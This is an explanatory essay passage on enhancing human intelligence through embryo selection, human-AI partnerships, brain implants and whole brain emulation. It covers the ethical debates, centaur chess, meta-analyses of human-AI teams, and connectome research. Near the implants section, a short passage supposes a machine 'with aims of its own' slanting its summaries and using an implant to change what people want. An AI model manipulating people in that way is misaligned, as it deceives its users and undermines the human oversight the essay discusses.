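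The reversal test is a strong challenge to people who predict bad consequences but cannot say what makes the present level of intelligence special. It is weaker against people who value what already exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Someone who agrees can oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence without thinking that its current level is the best possible. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way for opponents to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

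The test has a more serious limitation when used to defend a route to superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that it is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. It is hard to believe that human intelligence is at the best level within a five-point range, but much easier to believe that the best level is somewhere between ours and a superintelligence's. The test therefore supports embryo selection better than it supports the ambitious forms of iterated selection.

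### Autonomy and giftedness

Bostrom and Ord discuss only consequences, but two of the best-known objections are mostly about other concerns. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that people need to see their lives as their own to shape and themselves as the equals of everyone else. A child whose parents designed her genes would have their intentions built into her body. She could argue with her upbringing and quit the piano if she hated it, but she could not undo her parents' choice of genes.

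Defenders of enhancement can reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that an unselected child is no freer for having received hers by chance. Habermas thinks chance is different because no other person decides the outcome. Defenders can also point out that intelligence is useful in almost any life, so parents who select for it aren't forcing their child into a particular career. Habermas doubts that parents can know that even intelligence will benefit their child, since a very good memory, for example, might be a burden.

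His objection is stronger against editing than against selection. A woman who was edited as an embryo can complain that someone altered her. If her parents had instead picked her embryo from ten, she might dislike having been chosen for a purpose, but they would not have altered the life she would otherwise have had, because without that choice she would not exist. Iterated selection is closer to design, since the laboratory works towards a target and ends with an embryo that no couple would have produced by chance.

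The American philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with the parents. In his essay *The Case against Perfection* (2004), he argues that we should appreciate children as gifts, not treat them as products of our will, and that parenthood teaches an "openness to the unbidden". He thinks that enhancement expresses a drive for mastery that would damage this attitude even if the enhancement didn't harm the child. He makes the same complaint about parents who push their children too hard at school or in sport.

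This last point helps Sandel with the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord admit that his view may pass, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they do now. His critics have to show that choosing an embryo is compatible with accepting whatever child results. It often could be, since parents already choose when to conceive and whether to test for severe diseases, and most of them love the child they get. But a company that advertises 14 points encourages parents to expect a particular result, and results vary enough that many of them won't get it.

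### Inequality, eugenics and the law

A full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service, so the first users are mostly rich. Scores also work best for people of European ancestry. Gains of 3 or 6 points would add little to the advantages that rich children already have, but the added advantage could become a serious problem if selection is repeated over generations or replaced by a stronger method.

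Bostrom and Ord apply their test here by asking whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. They point out that nobody wants to withhold AIDS treatment or literacy from some people until everyone can have it. Governments could offer enhancement through public health care instead of banning it. These are good reasons not to reject a benefit merely because some people get it first. But the comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a more intelligent applicant may take a university place from someone else, whereas treating a rich patient for AIDS does not make a poor one sicker. How much inequality matters depends on whether intelligence mostly helps people compete or mostly helps them find cures and inventions that everyone can use.

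Critics also connect embryo selection with eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder in the twentieth century. Defenders reply that parents, not the state, now make the choice. That difference is important, but parents may still face some pressure to select. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents have a moral obligation to select the best child they can, and a society that accepted this might start to blame parents who refused. The UC Davis historian Emily Klancher Merchant notes that many of the technology leaders taking up polygenic selection also campaign for higher birth rates. Transhumanists have particular reason to take the worry about eugenics seriously, given Huxley's support for it.

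The law treats selection and editing differently. American clinics may screen embryos for intelligence, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* complains that companies have little obligation to reveal the science behind their tests. Britain permits embryo testing only for serious medical conditions and forbids clinics to implant edited embryos. China made implanting them a crime after He's experiment, for which a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015, the U.S. Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

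## Joining people to computers

Embryo selection can't enhance people who are already alive, but joining them to computers might. Some leaders of AI companies think humanity will have to do this to keep up with AI. They call it merging, a word that covers everything from working with a machine through a screen and keyboard, as many people already do, to having a brain–computer interface surgically implanted. Such a device reads signals from the nervous system, writes signals to it, or both.

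Each is a form of intelligence amplification, the use of tools, interfaces or biological change to increase what a person can do intellectually. Researchers can already test the looser arrangement by measuring whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone.

### Licklider's partnership and Engelbart's tools

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared the partnership he wanted between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect depends on the tree for food, and the tree cannot reproduce without it. When Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he spent hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to compare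 them. He proposed that computers do this clerical work while people set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results.

Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to be permanent, as many later advocates of merging hope it will be. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future. The partnership might last 10 years or 500, and he thought those years should be the most creative in human history.

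The engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory later invented the computer mouse, treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He argued that improving any part could improve the person's thinking. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) defines the goal as increasing someone's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart also observed that people affect the world only through "limited motor channels". Advocates of brain implants now emphasize this limit, but Engelbart worked on better tools for people with ordinary hands and eyes.

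### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program before choosing a move. He hoped the program would prevent blunders while the human planned. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines, and the mixed teams became known as centaurs.

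Two American amateurs with three computers won the first big freestyle chess tournament, in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the machines, and concludes that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong computer alone (quoted by Eugene Wei in *The geek shall inherit the earth*). Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-computer teams, or centaurs, consistently took first place in the eight main freestyle events between 2005 and 2008, although engines were already stronger than any human.

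Centaurs probably had only a small advantage over computers playing alone. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine to grade 850 freestyle performances and almost as many by computers alone from the same years. Centaurs gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the move the later engine rated best. But their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

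Engines kept improving, and in a 2017 freestyle tournament an engine finished first and the best centaur came third. Correspondence chess should suit centaurs better, because players may use engines and have days to think about each move. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship with twelve more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. But an anonymous commenter in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd championship, which began in 2022.

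The forum count is unofficial, but *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) also describes how hard it has become to win at the highest level. It attributes the poor result of Russia's correspondence team mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. If that is right, a good player could not make up for weaker hardware.

All these draws don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so two people could each improve their engine's play and still draw with each other. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an interview with the American player Wolff Morrow, claims that people and engines work out openings together. A commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* describes searching opening books for mistakes that engines can't easily spot, then steering opponents towards them. These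 players know the game well, but they have an interest in believing that they matter. A better test would match them against the same engines running unattended.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cites evidence that chess ability predicts results less well once strong engines are involved. Skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines becomes more important.

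### Experiments on people working with AI

The same review separates two things that a partnership might achieve:

- augmentation = team's score − person's score
- synergy = team's score − the higher of the person's score and the machine's score

A team of a person and a machine can easily do better than the person alone without doing better than the machine alone. If the person scores 60 alone, the machine 90 and the team 80, the person has gained 20 points, but the machine would have scored 10 points more without the person.

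Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for synergy in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together, which gave 370 comparisons. To combine results from different kinds of test, they expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

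Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. They beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI.

One of the studies shows the contrast using the same procedure for different tasks. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people managed 55 per cent, and the two together reached 69. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision, so poor judgement about when to overrule the AI lowered the combined score.

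A later analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. It uses an almost entirely new set of studies and finds much the same thing.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative |
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons that also tested AI alone | 370 | 171 |
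| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so it probably includes little on the newest models.

Neither analysis shows that partnership always fails. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI took different parts of a job. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better at creating things than at making decisions, although when creating things, their gain over the better partner working alone was not clearly above zero. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep up with a superintelligence by working beside it, because the AI would be the stronger partner at nearly everything.

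### Why Musk and Altman want a closer connection

Advocates of implants could answer that these teams were slowed by people having to read an AI's advice and type replies, and that a direct link might do better. Elon Musk makes roughly this argument. MIT Technology Review reports that he wants a "symbiosis with machines" through a brain device he calls a neural lace, which would overcome the limits on human input and output. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and two years later he co-founded the implant company Neuralink. The company says it aims first to restore abilities to people with medical needs and later to extend human abilities more generally. Unlike Bernal, who wanted to wire brains to one another, Musk mainly wants to wire them to machines.

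Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a different justification in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argues that superhuman AI will arrive unless we destroy ourselves first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He would therefore prefer "one team" whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, people may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

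Altman uses the word "merge" loosely. He suggests that it could mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot, and that the merge has already begun because phones and social media control so much of our behaviour. This weakens his argument, since being influenced by a machine doesn't mean sharing its goals. His own example is his addiction to the internet, which he had to make an effort to resist.

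According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, too, people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world. Altman has recently sounded more cautious. The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 essay with a May 2026 post in which he said OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than entities that replace them.

### How an implant works

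Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close enough to a neuron can detect them. Most current implants for paralysed people turn these pulses into commands in the following way:

1. A surgeon places electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement, which often stays active after an injury or illness has cut it off from the muscles.
2. A chip amplifies the signals and counts the pulses at each electrode many times a second.
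3. The patient tries to make particular movements on request, and a learning algorithm, called a decoder, finds the pattern of activity that goes with each one.
4. The decoder then uses new activity to estimate what the patient is trying to do and moves a cursor, types a letter or produces a speech sound. For speech, a language model helps to assemble the sounds into likely words.

These devices pick up a patient's deliberate attempts to move a hand or speak, not thoughts in general.

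Stimulation works in the other direction, using small currents to make nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants have long done this to the auditory nerve so that deaf people can hear, and experimental implants in the brain's touch area can make a paralysed person feel pressure on a fingertip. Writing a fact or an idea into the brain is far beyond these implants, because nobody knows which neurons would have to fire.

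### What the trials have achieved

The most thorough safety record comes from BrainGate, an American academic programme. In 2023 its researchers reported on 14 adults who had received implants since 2004. They recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, but no deaths, brain infections or lasting disability caused by the device. Synchron, a company that avoids open brain surgery by passing its electrodes through a blood vessel, reported similar safety results for six American patients over their first year.

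Performance has improved a great deal. In 2021 a man with a BrainGate implant wrote 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. Two years later a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly reached 62 words a minute through a speech decoder that got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 researchers at UC Davis reported 97.5 per cent accuracy for another patient at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

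Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received one in January 2024. Within weeks, many of the threads had pulled out of his brain, and his control of the cursor got worse until the company changed its software. According to Neuralink, he later reached a best score of 8 bits per second at clicking on squares in a grid. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct click is worth 10 bits because it picks one of 2<sup>10</sup> possibilities, so 8 bits per second is about 48 correct clicks a minute after subtracting mistakes. Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 bits per second with a mouse. In January 2026 Neuralink said that 21 people had enrolled in its trials.

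Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company has raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Altman, in a personal capacity, co-founded it with the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* says that AI will speed up the research and help interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy signals.

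The company has considered avoiding electrodes in brain tissue. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach* relays a Bloomberg report from August 2025 that the company might use gene therapy to modify brain cells, then detect and influence them with an ultrasound device implanted in the head. Altman has said he would not sew anything to his own brain. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him as wanting to think something and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps through a "read-only" device. Such a device would replace only the keyboard, because the answer would still reach him through his eyes or ears.

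### Whether bandwidth is what holds people back

Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. An expert typist can type 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

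Slow fingers could explain the typist's limit, so Zheng and Meister also consider tasks that depend on taking in and remembering information. People who memorise packs of cards or strings of digits in competitions, or who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, process information at similar rates. Yet the senses collect roughly a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the bottleneck is inside the brain, and they predict that an implant would let Musk communicate at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could already reach by telephone.

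Their number depends on how they counted. A 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues put speech at a higher rate, about 39 bits per second, partly because it took less account of how predictable language is. But even that is far less than a computer can transmit, and the higher figure would not help Musk much if the same limit applied to thought.

A more serious objection is that the estimate covers only what people express or can later report. Someone who pictures a face may have much more in mind than they could describe in a minute, and an implant might one day send the whole image. Zheng and Meister doubt that the inner picture is as detailed as it feels. Neither side can settle this yet, because current decoders rely on deliberate attempts to act and share the limits of such action.

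The best speech implants are still much slower than ordinary talking, so a healthy person would not communicate any faster with one today. They can greatly help paralysed patients, whom illness or injury has left able to express far less than their minds could produce. The medical case for implants therefore holds without Musk's premise, on which his argument for keeping up with AI depends.

### What the human part would contribute

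Even if the connection were perfect, the machine part would keep improving while the brain stayed roughly as it was, so the brain would do a shrinking share of the thinking. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, when a machine is much better than a person at a particular decision, the person has few chances to improve the machine's choices and many to make them worse.

For example, a machine might get 990 out of 1,000 decisions right. A skilled person working with it might catch half of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrule 2 per cent of its correct decisions. The team would gain 5 correct decisions and lose about 20, so it would get about 975 right. The person would help only if they overruled fewer than about 1 in 200 correct decisions.

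The weaker partner may still contribute something useful. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired a chess program trained to imitate good amateurs with another that learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. When the partners were similar in strength, a chooser trained by trial and error raised the team's score from 0.40 to 0.54, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. When the researchers made the self-taught program much stronger, neither this chooser nor an expert chess engine in the same role made the team better than that program alone.

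But an "oracle" that simulated how each choice would turn out still found enough good moves from the imitator to improve on the stronger program. The difficulty was therefore knowing when to use the imitator's moves. The oracle also had information that no real team would have about how the opponent would reply.

Advocates of merging can best reply by dropping the claim that people would make the machine more capable and arguing instead that people would decide what it is for. Choosing goals doesn't require much bandwidth. At 10 bits per second, a person could in principle choose one of about a thousand plans every second. A person can also be the authority on what they want without being good at getting it, just as a patient can choose between treatments that only a surgeon could carry out.

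This works only while people can understand the plans they are choosing between. If they can't, they have to rely on the machine's summaries, which a machine with aims of its own could slant. Merging would then still require alignment, and an AI that reliably cared about people could also look after those without implants. An implant might help with alignment by detecting reactions that people can't put into words, but it would also give a badly aligned machine a direct way to change what they want.

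Competition makes a human veto hard to keep. A team that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't, so people who merged with AI to avoid being left behind would face pressure to hand over more and more decisions. Altman calls for worldwide coordination, which could ease that pressure, but coordination strong enough to protect human vetoes might also be strong enough to slow down AI.

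People may also want to understand more for its own sake, whether or not a machine needs their help. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, and taught them to four elite grandmasters. Their play improved, and they could use what they had learned without the program, though they were still far weaker than AlphaZero.

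## Copying a human brain into a computer

A brain joined to a computer stays as slow as it was before. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would remove this limit by turning the brain itself into software. Many transhumanists want to upload themselves mainly to avoid dying. But people can speed up, copy and edit software, so uploading might also eventually lead to superintelligence.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the plan that researchers still use as a starting point. It defines an emulation as reproducing the original's results through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate her style closely, but if you asked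 about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

### From a preserved brain to a running program

1. **Preserve.** Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. **Scan.** A machine cuts it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and electron microscopes photograph each slice.
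3. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It includes the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
4. **Assign behaviour.** Modellers give every cell and synapse equations for how it responds to signals, based on its structure and on recordings from living brains.
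5. **Run.** A computer updates all the cells and synapses many times a second and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain. The person therefore has to be dead already or die in the process.

People could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, just as someone can run an old game on a new computer without knowing how the game works. But Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on what they call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the small parts no longer matter individually. An emulator of an old computer can ignore single electrons because only the bits affect the result. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains don't either, emulating a brain is infeasible.

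### How much computing an emulation needs

No one knows where that level is, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for several. The table gives some of their figures for running one human brain in real time. The forecasts are for when a million dollars would buy enough processing power, depending on how fast computers improved.

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Forecast |
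|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008–2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033–2068 |
| The same, plus chemical concentrations | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044–2087 |
| The same, plus proteins, their states and locations | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2063–2119 |
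| Individual molecules | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111–2201 |

For the electrical model, they assumed 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. These numbers are very rough. Their inputs for the firing of individual neurons multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, not the 10<sup>18</sup> they list. Most experts at the workshop behind the plan expected emulation to need something between the second and fourth rows, which differ in processing power by a factor of ten million.

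Hardware has reached the bottom of that range. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. Supercomputers of its class typically cost about $600 million, far more than a million dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom's slower forecast looks better, because it implied that a billion-dollar project would reach 10<sup>18</sup> in about 2023. The Colossus cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built for AI could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> lower-precision operations a second, a hundredth of what the electrical model requires. Companies have since built larger clusters.

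Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic because they use equations that need less computation. They estimate that a cluster like Colossus might run a human brain with five compartments per neuron, if the connections between chips were fast enough. Those connections have improved much more slowly than the chips. Their model also leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories.

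Researchers have already simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the network was not a copy of any person's brain, because the researchers estimated its connections from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing a great many neurons.

### What scientists have mapped so far

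In 2024 an international team published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, estimates that correcting the first version took 33 person-years. Scientists have since mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings.

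The largest comparable map from a mouse, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the fly's brain, but about ten times as many synapses. The researchers had also recorded activity from many of the same neurons while the mouse watched films, so others can compare a neuron's activity with its connections.

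The largest such map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed the tissue while treating a patient for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells, but people had fully checked only 104 neurons when the team released the data. Each neuron took experts more than three and a half hours. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in one brain would take about 150 million person-years.

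Better software is reducing this burden. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 a neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill more than two billion terabytes before compression. Zanichelli and colleagues describe mapping a mammal's brain as technically hard but not fundamentally limited, since preserved tissue can be stored for as long as the work takes.

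### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Scientists have had a connectome of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, yet nobody has faithfully emulated it. The best models crawl realistically and respond to simple cues, but they don't reproduce everything the worm can do and learn.

A connectome lacks much of the information that determines how signals travel. Mineault lists the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron among the missing details. Most connectomes also have little information about the chemicals and receptors at each synapse, and none about how a synapse changes as the animal learns. Hormones and non-neuronal brain cells may matter too.

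In an experiment on the worm C. elegans, researchers used light to activate neurons and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

Some of the missing information may be recoverable from the structure. In mouse cortex, for example, larger synapses are reliably stronger. Synaptic strengths matter for uploading because a person's memories probably depend on them. A model with the right connections but the wrong strengths might behave like a human being, but not like the particular person whose brain was copied.

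Modellers could fill the gaps by recording every neuron in a living brain, but no one has done that in any animal at the speed neurons fire. In one study of eight human patients, a single probe recorded at most about a hundred neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure relates to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, then apply what they learn to mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

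### The fly that Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded

In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that the firm had uploaded a fruit fly. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a model built only from the fly's connectome, the number of synapses in each connection, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple model of a neuron. The model controlled a simulated body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes the company's video, in which a virtual fly searches for pieces of banana and stops to groom itself.

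The brain model came from work by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that activating a virtual fly's sugar-sensing neurons could trigger a feeding response. This was a real scientific result, but they gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of all the connections with a single constant. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report on the field and owns shares in Eon.

Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". The neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari thought the post was not enough to support the company's claims, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking for careful definitions and agreed tests.

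A preprint published two weeks later gives a strong reason for caution. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the researchers got a network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the network's wiring can't have held instructions for walking on six legs. Training part of such a system can produce lifelike movement whatever brain is put in. Mineault found the same problem in a wave of hobby projects in September 2026, including a virtual fly that seemed to play the video game Beat Saber. Its maker admitted that the fly had learned one track and made little use of what it saw.

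A better test would be to damage the brain model and see whether the virtual fly's behaviour changed in the same way as that of a real fly with the same injury. Sandberg and Bostrom set a stricter standard for emulating an individual. The emulation should be recognisable as that animal and keep most of its memories and skills. None of Andregg's four ingredients would let the virtual fly form a new memory. Eon nevertheless hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly.

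### How an emulated person could become superintelligent

The economist Robin Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* (2016) that brain emulation works and arrives before other human-level AI. He uses standard economics to predict what the resulting society would be like. In his forecast, a typical emulated person, or em, runs about a thousand times faster than a human.

An emulated physicist running at that speed would do a thousand years of thinking in a calendar year. But a ten-second remark from a human colleague would seem to her to last almost three hours, and a week-long experiment would seem to last 19 years. If a project used to take her eight weeks of thinking and two weeks of waiting for equipment, the thinking would shrink to about 80 minutes but the waiting would still take two weeks, so she would finish only about five times faster. A mathematician who never had to wait for anything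 would get nearly the full thousandfold gain.

Such speeds are a long way off. The human-sized simulation on 14,000 chips would need to run at least 65,000 times faster. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because each step of an emulation depends on the one before. A neuron takes roughly a millisecond to signal to another, so a computer emulating the brain at a thousand times that speed would have about a microsecond to pass on each signal. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, and today's networks are slower than light.

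Running an em faster may not make it superintelligent. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran very fast for a thousand years. Some problems may likewise be beyond any human mind. But a great many are hard mainly because people run out of time, and an em that could do a thousand years' work in one year would far surpass the best human minds at those.

Copying ems could add as much as running them faster. Training a good engineer takes many years, but an em engineer could be copied in a moment. Hanson expects employers to copy the most productive people so often that most ems descend from fewer than a thousand humans. An em could make a hundred copies of herself in the morning, have each try a different approach to a problem, and keep only the one that succeeded. Hanson thinks ems might see the ending of the other copies as something like forgetting a day.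 Competition among so many copies would push wages down to the cost of running them, so most ems would work nearly all the time.

Editing an emulation is the most likely way to get a mind that is better as well as faster, since making it more accurate only makes it a closer copy of the original brain. Hanson expects only small changes at first, because people can build an emulation without understanding how it works. But an emulation is much easier to experiment on than a living brain, because researchers could save a copy, change it, test it and go back to the original if the change failed. If emulations are conscious, each failed test might leave a person confused or suffering.

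### Moravec's transfer and Chalmers's hundred months

All this could happen even if no one survived being uploaded. The patient has more reason than her employer to care whether the upload is the same person she was. Sandberg and Bostrom include personal identity among their criteria for success but set it aside as a philosophical question.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children, described a copying procedure meant to reassure the patient. She stays awake while a robot surgeon opens her skull and scans the outermost layer of her brain. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and gives her a button. While she holds it down, the program takes over from the real tissue. If she notices a difference, the surgeon adjusts the program until she no longer does. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent,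 removes the layer and starts on the next one. Eventually her skull is empty, and her mind is running on a computer that can be connected to a new body.

The appeal of this is that she never seems to stop existing. Chalmers turns the same idea into an argument. He imagines replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with artificial parts that do the same job:

1. Replacing 1 per cent leaves him the same person as he was the month before.
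2. If he is the same person from each month to the next, he is the same person at the end as at the start.
3. So after 100 months, the entirely artificial man is the one who began.

Someone who thinks a person needs enough of the original brain will reject the first step. They don't have to say which month is fatal, because a heap of sand can be destroyed grain by grain even though no single removal seems to destroy it. Chalmers's argument still counts somewhat against this view, because the man would notice nothing at any stage and his friends would see no change.

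### The problem of two copies

Suppose instead that a scanner could copy the man's brain without harming it. He walks out of the clinic while the upload wakes up in the computer. They are now two people with different experiences, and the upload is evidently not him. Chalmers, who also gives this argument, asks why killing the man during the scan should make any difference, since his death would not bring him into the computer.

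Defenders of uploading can reply that a person survives as whoever continues their memories and character, provided there is only one candidate. This view allows a person to survive uploading, but it makes survival depend, oddly, on what happens to the original body. A man whose brain was copied would survive in the computer if the clinic destroyed his body, but not if a nurse saved it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more radical answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that we should care whether someone in the future will be connected to us by memory, intentions and character, not whether they will be the same person as us. More than one future person could be connected to us in this way. On his view, the man loses little if he dies and the upload lives on. Many people can't believe this when they imagine being the man left in the clinic.

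The philosopher Susan Schneider uses a similar case in *Artificial You* (2019) to argue that a person can't just be a pattern of information, because two things can share a pattern but can't both be the same person. She suggests that survival also requires an unbroken path through space and time, which a file sent to a computer doesn't have. Moravec's patient has a better claim to such a path, because her program takes over from her brain piece by piece. A second copy that the surgeon ran afterwards would not have done so.

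Nobody has a method for gradually replacing a living brain. Connectome researchers instead slice up dead brains, and people have the least reason to expect to survive uploading done that way.

### Doubts about consciousness

Schneider also doubts that an upload would be conscious. Chalmers's argument for substrate independence assumes replacement parts that do exactly what neurons do, and she points out that real chips may not. She suggests testing whether chips can support consciousness by using them to replace parts of the brain involved in it. If a patient reported losing some of her conscious experience, and engineers could never make a chip that prevented the loss, that would be evidence that chips can't support consciousness.

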